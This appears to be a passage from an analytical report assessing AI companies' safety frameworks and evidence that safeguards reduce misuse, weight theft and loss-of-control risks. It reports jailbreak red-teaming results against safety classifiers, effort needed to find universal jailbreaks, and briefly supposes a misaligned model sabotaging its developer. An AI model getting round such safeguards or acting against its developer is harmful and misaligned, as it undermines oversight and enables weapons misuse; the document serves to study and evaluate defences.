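The overall score is a weighted average. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI second with 33, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, last with 8. The median was 18 percent. The documents were graded against a deliberately ambitious standard, so 34 percent does not mean that Anthropic had dealt with a third of its risks. The numbers were quite different when the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against an easier standard, the 42 policies from the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*.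 No company scored above 82 percent on that measure.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion. The answer is 54 percent, three times the median. (The abstract gives 51 percent. The difference comes from the criteria on risk analysis, where the summary seems to use 28 percent, the best score of any single company, instead of 39 percent, the score for combining every company's best.)

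Companies could therefore improve their frameworks a lot without inventing anything new. But 54 percent is probably a little too high, because the highest of twelve scores is often one the grader set too high. Suppose all twelve companies deserve 25 percent on a criterion, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of getting 50 percent by mistake. The chance that at least one mistake raises the highest score to 50 percent is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent.

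### Where the trace breaks

Five parts of SaferAI's audit bear most directly on tracing:

| What the framework should contain | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling: the steps by which a model could lead to harm | 4% | 13.5% | 41% (Meta) |
| Reasons to think that the thresholds and mitigations together keep risk at an acceptable level | 0% | 17.5% | 50% (Google DeepMind) |
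| Proof that security measures are sufficient | 0% | 10% | 50% (Amazon) |
| Proof that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | 0% | 17.5% | 25% (six companies) |
| Assurance against loss of control | 0% | 6% | 30% (OpenAI) |

Anthropic came first overall but does not have the sole top score in any of these rows. A company that adopted every peer's best practice would still score only 25 percent for proof that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient, because no company has scored higher.

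Meta did best on risk modelling because of its threat scenarios. xAI came second, with 31 percent. It sets out five steps by which someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, and Stelling and colleagues consider this practice the best in the industry. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were.

xAI's framework is also an example of a threat without much mitigation. It scored 0 percent for security measures, since it states only that xAI has "implemented appropriate information security standards", and 5 percent for reducing risk in general. Amazon has the opposite problem. Its framework contains nearly three pages on security, down to the encryption standards, and scored 74 percent for them, more than any other. But Amazon got only 11 percent for risk modelling, so a reader learns much more about the locks than about the burglars.

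Google DeepMind got its 50 percent for publishing the reasons for its security levels. The six companies that scored 25 percent for proof that their safeguards against misuse are sufficient mostly described how to test those safeguards. Amazon and Microsoft, for instance, promise to evaluate a model again once its safeguards are in place. Retesting is sensible, but Stelling and colleagues were looking for evidence, published in advance, that the planned safeguards would be good enough.

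Nine of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on assurance against loss of control, which corresponds to Acme's T3. OpenAI scored highest, partly because it lists conditions under which a misaligned model would be acceptable, such as the model being unable to carry out tasks on its own. These conditions describe a safe model but not how to make one.

In the audit, nine of the twelve companies scored 0 percent for committing to look for unknown risks before release, and the other three scored at most 10 percent. OpenAI's first framework had included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk.

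### What the total hides

The five parts in the table make up only about a fifth of SaferAI's overall score. Proof that safeguards against misuse are sufficient counts for 1.75 percent of the overall score. A company that raised its score for this proof from 25 to 100 percent would gain about 1.3 points overall, slightly less than the 1.4 points it would gain by creating a management risk committee as good as the best one in the audit. Both are worth having, but the proof would be far harder to produce, and outsiders would learn much more about T1 from it.

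Readers who care mainly about tracing can recalculate the ranking from these five parts. Under SaferAI's weights, Meta leads with 28 percent, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each score about 23 percent. Under equal weights, Google DeepMind leads with 27 percent and Anthropic drops to fifth. The order at the top therefore means little, but no company reaches 30 percent under either weighting.

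G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, ranked third overall with 24 percent but eighth on tracing under either set of weights. Its high overall rank is largely due to governance, where it scored 90 percent each for its risk committee, its external audits and its channels for staff to report problems. It scored 0 percent for proof that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient.

Stelling and colleagues disclose in footnotes that SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework. The graders weren't necessarily lenient, since G42 may have done well simply because its advisers knew what SaferAI looks for. In that case, though, the score partly measures how closely G42 followed SaferAI's advice. Neither of the other audits covers G42, so its score can't be compared with theirs. Readers can still check SaferAI's reasoning, because it published a justification for each of its 780 scores.

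### Mapping mitigations to risks

The Transparency Index includes a more direct question about tracing, which is whether a company discloses how its mitigations map to its risks. An unofficial copy of the index's data gives these counts for the 13 companies:

| What the company discloses | Companies |
|---|---|
| A list of its mitigations | 8 |
| Which risks the mitigations address | 5 |
| How well the mitigations work | 3 |
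| Enough detail for outsiders to reproduce that evaluation | 0 |

The counts are provisional and should be checked against Stanford's own data before anyone relies on them. If they are right, fewer companies remain at each step of the trace between threats and mitigations. This would fit a wider pattern that Wan and colleagues found in safety testing, where companies usually disclose that they have tested for dangerous abilities and risks but often give too little detail for others to repeat the tests.

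Most of the index covers other subjects, such as training data, computing power and economic effects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) updated its indicators and made several of them stricter, which may explain part of the fall in scores. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but later stopped doing so.

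The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into the index. Those that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, and the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. A low score may therefore be partly due to a company not preparing its own report.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's own panel grades safety frameworks, using SaferAI's categories and some evidence that SaferAI supplied. The evidence extends to 3 June 2026, so it includes newer frameworks than SaferAI's December audit did.

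The reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling but found it inadequate for chemical and biological risks, which is a serious weakness for T1. They also credited Google DeepMind for matching its security levels to the RAND scale. SaferAI had praised both strengths, but their agreement is weak confirmation because the reviewers had seen SaferAI's evidence.

The panel found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". It gave xAI a D for its framework. The grades also reflect more than published documents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework but got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

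Some indicators elsewhere in the index cover evidence that a trace needs. One is whether a company runs human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. No company had run one on the flagship model the institute assessed. Another is whether outside experts review a company's own safety tests, and almost no company had a fully independent review.

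The index also covers the timing of tests. OpenAI told the institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This timing matters little for T1 but a lot for T3, because a model that acts against its developer can do so as soon as staff start using it.

Two further indicators relate to particular pathways. One is whether customers can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and the other is how a company controls the models its own staff use. However, the panel grades only whole domains, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. A company's C for current harms, for instance, combines its protection against such training with its record on privacy and military work.

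Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's overall average was 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The report's main table gives OpenAI a C, which looks like a drop from its C+ in the previous edition, but the report's text gives it a C+.

### Why the rankings differ

Five companies appear in both SaferAI's audit and the AI Safety Index:

| Company | SaferAI, overall, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, frameworks, July 2026 | AI Safety Index, overall, July 2026 |
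|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The audits differ mainly in how they rank Meta and Google DeepMind. Meta is slightly ahead in SaferAI's audit but behind in the AI Safety Index. It is also behind Google in the Transparency Index, where it came last of the six companies that the researchers have assessed every year. AI Lab Watch, an older scorecard, put Google DeepMind at 20 percent and Meta at 5 percent.

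Stelling and colleagues say they count only explicit commitments in a company's framework. Meta's framework is more explicit about risk modelling and monitoring after release, whereas Google DeepMind's often uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other audits also give credit for safety research and model cards, of which Google DeepMind has more. SaferAI's approach is better for finding out what a company has promised, while the AI Safety Index is better for a general impression of its safety work.

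Meta's lead is also too small to mean much, at less than one point before rounding. SaferAI gave Meta 50 percent for publishing its risk models, a criterion worth 4 percent of the total. If the graders had chosen 25 percent instead, Meta would have lost a full point and fallen behind. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between those two scores "is not always sharp".

### Judgement in the scores

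At SaferAI, one researcher first scored three of the four groups of criteria, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency. This should catch careless mistakes, but it doesn't show how often two people would independently reach the same score. The two scorers of the White House commitments agreed on only 76 percent of yes-or-no questions, and agreement would probably be lower on a seven-step scale.

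In SaferAI's audit, Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0 percent for numerical safeguard targets, such as a refusal rate above 99 percent, even though xAI's framework contains the limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries. They may have counted this figure under another criterion or thought it too narrow, but another grader could reasonably have given xAI some credit for it.

The Future of Life Institute handles disagreement among its expert reviewers by averaging their grades. This reduces the influence of any one reviewer, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that everyone chose C or that some chose A and others F.

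### Documents and practice

A company's actual precautions can be better or worse than the ones it publishes. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The press sometimes overlooks this distinction. Semafor's headline about an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), describes what companies do, but the ratings cover what they have written.

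A company can score well for a commitment that is well documented but poor. For example, it might set a capability threshold far too high to identify a dangerous model in time, or promise an audit and then choose an auditor with too little expertise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect these problems.

SaferAI also leaves out system cards and risk reports, which matters most for the low scores on proof. Stelling and colleagues have good reasons for this, since cards vary widely in detail and a company that tests one model hasn't committed to testing the next. But companies publish most of their test results in cards. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its biological safeguards, for example, would not raise OpenAI's score. A score of 25 percent therefore shows that a framework contains little proof, but the company may have better evidence elsewhere.

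Theft of the weights is harder still to assess. Companies rarely disclose what they spend to protect their weights, so the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade them on it. It looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models instead. A company could test carefully whether its model can hack other people's computers while leaving its own computers poorly guarded. An outsider who used the index to fill in Acme's table would learn something about T1 and T3 but very little about T2.

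### Comparing versions

Repeated audits can also show when a commitment gets weaker. Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and both lost points:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside red teams will test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside red teams unredacted publications |
| Google DeepMind | Red-teaming and new threat models will lead to updates of the safety case | The safety case "may be updated" if monitoring makes this necessary |
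| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI research that gives an example, twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress | A threshold based on "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee the framework | An "appropriate governance function" does |

Stelling and colleagues note that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying the public text. But neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had learned something or just wanted more freedom. Anthropic did publish long explanations with version 3, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. SaferAI's December score of 50 percent for Anthropic's commitment to stop development is based on the older text, and the current version would probably score lower.

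The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. A framework can grow longer and more detailed at the same time, so its average score over many criteria may rise even though it has lost its most important commitment. Readers of these scores should also compare the wording of the few commitments that would stop a release.

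## Experiments on whether safeguards reduce a threat

It takes an experiment to find out whether a safeguard promised in a framework works. For Acme's T1, in which an outsider misuses the hosted model, a researcher could measure three effects: how many dangerous requests the classifier blocks; how much time, money or skill an attacker needs to get a usable answer anyway; and whether fewer people succeed in making a toxic agent. The last matters most, but most published studies measure blocking, which requires little more than a model and a list of questions.

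### From blocked requests to less harm

Suppose 100 people try to make a toxic agent. With no model, 2 of them succeed, and with Acme's unprotected model, 6 do. Even a perfect classifier could prevent only 4 of those 6 successes, because the other 2 people don't need the model. A classifier that blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests therefore cuts successes by two-thirds at most. If half of the 4 people who need the model rephrase their questions until they get an answer, or switch to another company's model, the classifier prevents 2 of the 6 successes, or a third.

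To get from the 95 percent to the third, Acme has to make assumptions about things that a blocking test doesn't measure:

- whether the test requests resemble the ones a real attacker would make
- how many people give up after a refusal
- whether the blocked answers would have been correct
- whether the attacker could have done the rest of the work, such as handling the ingredients

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tests whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions, including some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. Of the 52 models tested, the least cautious refused under 10 percent of the dangerous questions and the most cautious refused nearly all of them. Almost every model answered almost every harmless question, so a model can refuse dangerous questions without becoming useless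 to biologists. SecureBio has not yet added jailbreaks to the test, so it only measures how models respond to someone who asks plainly and stops at the first refusal.

Even a blocking result can be hard to attribute to a particular safeguard. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, added outside filters to commercial models and asked them matched risky and harmless questions on the same biological topics. Two of the six combinations of model and filter met the study's standard. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus, whose own refusals already produced a gap of 55 percentage points between risky and harmless questions. One filter reduced that gap by about 4 points and the other didn't change it. Anyone who looked only at the final answers would have wrongly credited the filters with the gap.

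Mahato then tried the same two combinations on 104 new pairs of questions. Both still intervened more often on the risky questions, but they may also have interfered with as many as 52 percent of the harmless ones for one combination and 41 percent for the other, above the study's limit of 20 percent. The study also tested AI graders meant to check whether an edited answer still contained dangerous material, and none was reliable enough. Mahato therefore claims only that the combinations intervene selectively, not that they remove dangerous content or reduce biological risk.

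### Classifiers on requests and answers

Some of the best evidence on how much effort attacks take comes from Anthropic's classifiers. The company trains them on artificial examples based on a "constitution", written rules about what a model may and may not help with. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for requests and another for answers. It refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and added 23 percent to computing costs, which made it awkward to use in a real product.

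*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a later version of that system with three successors. Red-teamers looked for a universal jailbreak that would get a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

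| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
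| Production system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

There is strong evidence that the production system costs less than a twentieth as much to run as the first system in the table. The improvement in security is less certain because the red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If the production system were as weak as the system above it in the table, red-teamers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48 percent of the time. If it were as weak as the first system, that would happen about 12 percent of the time. The comparison is also imperfect because the systems protected different Claude models and the red-teamers' questions and payments changed partway through.

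The hours are more useful to Acme than the rates. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and the single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. That is a serious obstacle for a casual user, but less than a week of full-time work. If the first attacker posts the jailbreak online, the next one needs only a few minutes to use it, until the company repairs the classifier. A safety case that estimates risk from attackers' effort, as Clymer and colleagues' does, has to account for this sharing.

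The result also depends on who does the red-teaming. No red-teamer in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the production system during its test, but Acme should not assume that other red-teamers, or the same ones with more time, would also fail.

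Even an attacker who gets past the classifier might receive bad advice, because the jailbreak itself can make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one and 49 percent under the other. They warn, though, that other attacks could probably reduce accuracy less.

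*Constitutional Classifiers* instructs an AI grader to check whether an answer covers enough of the expected topics, with technical depth and concrete steps. The grader doesn't test the steps in a laboratory, so the grading can't establish how many of the answers it counts as successful attacks contain serious mistakes. An answer with nine correct steps and one mistake that makes the whole procedure fail could still count as a success.

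### Failure rates in November 2026

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, has more recent figures for a wider range of models. Gray Swan attacks each model with jailbreaks and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attempt may be one message or a longer conversation.

| Model and date of report | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
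| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, 17 November | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have about a 44 percent chance of breaking Astra's biological safeguards at least once, and about a 72 percent chance of breaking Neon's. After 100 attempts, both chances would be about 95 percent or more.

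Attempts aren't independent, however, and can be far from it, as a competition that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November shows. In total, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to a range of models, and 2.8 percent of the messages produced a break. Astra's biological rate, though close, isn't comparable, because the competition's rate counts each message as an attempt. The competition's rate varied from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

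All of the breaks came from 1,179 people, who averaged about 133 each. The other 3,329 never managed one, though some may have given up quickly. The overall average describes neither group well, so for T1, Acme would want to know which group a would-be poisoner with some chemistry training belongs to. Someone who failed could also become much more dangerous by copying someone who succeeded.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

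GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a report from August 2026, sorts developers' current practices into five kinds: filtering training data, training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use, controlling access, and evaluating models before release. Of these, only data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning dangerous material.

The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of some of them. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers found no loss of ability elsewhere. They then tested how much further training it would take to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (word fragments)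 of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

This matters for T2 as well as T1, because a model that never learned the material still lacks that knowledge after a thief copies the model or the developer publishes its weights.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The filtering proposed in China's framework has the same gap.

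It is also unclear how well the result applies to the largest models. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) warns that a model can sometimes work out dangerous knowledge by combining harmless pieces. More capable models are presumably better at this. The report adds that much of the relevant science is also essential for medicine, so removing all of it would severely reduce a model's usefulness. Developers therefore have to choose how much to remove, and an experiment that tests one choice gives little evidence about the effects of another.

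Attackers may also get help from other AI systems. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) looks at specialised biology software, some of which relies on filtered data or restricted access to prevent misuse. It suggests that AI agents may help users rebuild what the developers removed, using published papers and open-source programs. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, but a new version of *Deep Ignorance* should test it. The original experiment measured how much training it took to restore the knowledge. Acme would also want to know how long doing this takes a novice when an agent does the work.

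### Account checks and restricted access

There is much less evidence about access controls. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, current evaluations mostly cover safeguards on the model itself and leave gaps around access controls and monitoring after release. The report also finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work.

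SecureBio's related benchmark includes 149 questions that a model should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers. These questions can test whether the public and researcher versions of a company's model behave differently, but not whether an impostor can get verified.

Acme can't find that out by counting the applicants it turns away. Suppose 10,000 people apply for the less restricted version, and 5 of them want to cause harm. If the check rejects 5 percent of honest applicants and 80 percent of dangerous ones, Acme turns away about 504 people. With a useless check that rejects 5 percent of everyone, Acme turns away 500. The totals are almost the same, even though the first check stops four of the five dangerous applicants and the second probably stops none.

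Acme could run a better experiment by paying testers to apply with invented jobs, borrowed documents or real but irrelevant qualifications, and recording how many get in and how long it takes them. It could then ban the successful testers and time their return. These times would measure the effort needed to get access, and Acme could add them to the hours its red team needs to get past the classifier. The experiment wouldn't cover a genuine researcher who passes every check and later turns malicious, so Acme would still have to monitor approved users.

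GovAI recommends that companies report on safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model, because the same model may have different protections on different platforms. Separate reporting matters more with trusted access, where approved users get a less restricted form of a model. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is the less restricted form of Claude Fable 5.2.

### Trials with people

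Uplift trials come closest to measuring harm. Researchers give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do on tasks that resemble part of an attack. Because the tasks are harmless, even these trials measure harm only indirectly.

#### In the laboratory

The largest such trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

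Four people with models completed the three central tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without (6.6 percent), which was the study's main measure. People with models were more successful at growing cells (69 percent versus 55 percent), though chance could explain that difference. They also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

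So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against the very large uplift that some people expected from benchmark scores, but only weak evidence that the models gave no uplift.

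The experiment also left out some of what an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they completed the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. But they could work only during fixed hours, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong.

#### At a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on written and computer-based work. Their 57 novices tackled eight sets of biology problems, in some cases for up to 13 hours. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent with the internet alone to just over 17 percent with models, and on three of four benchmarks the novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. (The paper describes the gain as 4.16 times the accuracy, but that figure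 is a ratio of odds. The accuracy itself rose about three and a half times.)

Together, the two trials suggest that mid-2025 models helped novices much more with knowledge than with laboratory work. For T1, the remaining practical steps would then be a barrier themselves, though Acme could not assume that it would last.

#### With and without safeguards

To isolate the effect of a safeguard, researchers would have to give similar people the same model with and without it. None of these trials did that:

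| Trial | Safeguards on the model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Safety classifiers off | Internet only |
| Zhang and colleagues | On | Internet only |
| OpenAI, 2024, expert group | Refusals removed | Internet only |

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes the last trial. OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly. A second group, made up of students, did not get that version. The difference between the groups can't be attributed to refusals alone, because the experts also knew far more biology.

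Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, and conclude that current techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Participants answered benchmark questions, many of which a model might answer for any student, and someone who never meets a safeguard has no difficulty to report. The study also had no group using unprotected models, so we can't tell how much better the novices would have done without safeguards. The finding does show that safeguards still allowed a great deal of help on these tasks, which is worrying.

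SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra compared one model with and without its biological safeguards, but they counted refusals and involved no novices. A trial that combined the two designs would need three groups: one using the internet alone, one using a protected model and one using an unprotected model. If 10 percent of people succeed with the unprotected model and 5 percent with the protected one, researchers would need about 435 people in each of the two model groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly six times the size of each group in the laboratory trial. Tracking participants' progress step by step would require fewer people and would probably be more practical.

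The existing trials still help in judging safeguards because they put an upper limit on what a safeguard could achieve. A classifier can remove only the help that a model would otherwise give. If the unprotected models of mid-2025 barely raised the number of novices who finished the laboratory tasks, then even a perfect classifier on those models would barely have lowered that number. A company can't cite the laboratory trial as proof that its model is safe without safeguards and then credit its classifier with a large reduction in the same threat.

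### How results go out of date

That limit rises as models improve. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks from the laboratory trial. One task required participants to choose the right DNA fragments and then assemble them by hand. In the original records, 56 of the participants with models requested the correct materials and only 12 completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

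The notebooks showed that many people had requested several fragments, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate for the manual part could have been as high as 41 percent, compared with 21 percent on the original count. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial's reassuring result therefore partly reflected errors that developers have since fixed.

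A safeguard can become less adequate in this way without getting weaker. Suppose an older model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 percent to 1.4 percent, and Acme's safeguards remove three-quarters of the increase, leaving an uplift of 0.1 percentage points. If a newer model raises the chance from 1 percent to 5 percent and the safeguards remove the same share, the remaining uplift is 1 percentage point. That is ten times as much, though Acme's blocking tests would show no change.

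The safeguards change too, sometimes without an announcement. During the three months SecureBio was finishing its benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30 percent after Google added a layer of refusals outside the model. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing less, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A test result needs the test date as well as the model's name, because the safeguards can change while the name stays the same.

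Attackers also gain access to alternative models. SecureBio found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused less than half of the dangerous questions, and estimated that such models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. It concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive models are freely available. That conclusion is a little too harsh, since four months gives suppliers and governments some time to prepare, and the safeguards still cover any capabilities unique to the newest model. But Acme should measure the effect of its classifier against the best model an attacker could download instead, and repeat the comparison whenever a better one appears.

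Benchmarks become outdated faster than most safeguards. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about models, although some difficult ones still do. Trials with people stay informative for longer but take longer to run. A member of the laboratory trial's team, writing for METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

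The same article proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. The trials would then find some problems only after a model was in use. Under this proposal, that is acceptable for models whose weights a company keeps to itself, as long as the risk in the meantime is tolerable, because the company can still tighten the safeguards after release. For releases that a company can't reverse, such as published weights, the article calls for the evidence before release.

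## Incidents and disputes that tested the connections

In four cases from 2026, the trace from a mitigation to the threat it was meant to stop broke outside any experiment, each time at a different link. All four cases involve OpenAI or Anthropic, and these two companies also published most of the evidence.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a missing condition

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February and treated it as High capability for cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI chose this rating as a precaution. It had no definite proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

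Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating for cybersecurity also calls for safeguards against misalignment when staff use the model heavily inside the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had gone ahead without them and so had broken a promise that California's SB 53 made binding. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it needs these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company called its own wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

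OpenAI's reading makes sense as a threat model, since a model would probably need both hacking skill and long-range autonomy to sabotage its developer. But OpenAI held the two conditions to different standards of proof. It assumed the model had the hacking skill because it couldn't rule it out. It had no robust test of long-range autonomy either, but it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement to conclude that the model fell short. Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI says the model's results in simulated networks suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". If OpenAI had applied the "cannot rule out" standard to both conditions, the safeguards would probably have been required.

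They might not have been ready. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of coding models for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not prevent harm well enough to be an adequate safeguard for internal use.

The card traces misuse by customers much better, covering attackers, pathways, safeguards and tests, with a frank list of remaining risks. One of those risks is that an attacker splits a campaign into harmless-looking steps, as on the weakest line of Acme's bow-tie. OpenAI also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to build a universal jailbreak. The link from misalignment to its mitigation failed because the framework didn't make clear when the mitigation applied. OpenAI could have fixed that by publishing its interpretation before a model reached the threshold.

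California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters about plans for an AI accountability programme and discussed an investigation into sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

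### Eleven months without a classifier

Anthropic had unusually good experimental evidence for its biological classifiers, but in August it disclosed that the classifiers had blocked nothing from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models.

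The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so when a classifier flagged a conversation, nobody received the flag and no record of it remained for reviewers. Bow-tie diagrams tend to hide shared causes like this one. Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 had listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls as separate parts of its plan. On the contractors' route, one setting disabled the first two, and the third depended on the quality of each vendor's screening.

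Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had either good or bad purposes. This is more reassuring about the 62 than about the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic admits in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's questions would then look like ordinary red-teaming. If 10 of the 378 transcripts came from an impostor, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 43 percent of the time. Anthropic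 could have read the other 348. It could also have counted how many known red-teaming conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, which would have given some idea of what else it missed.

Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it also concluded that similar faults were now more likely to exist, and it raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It explained that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

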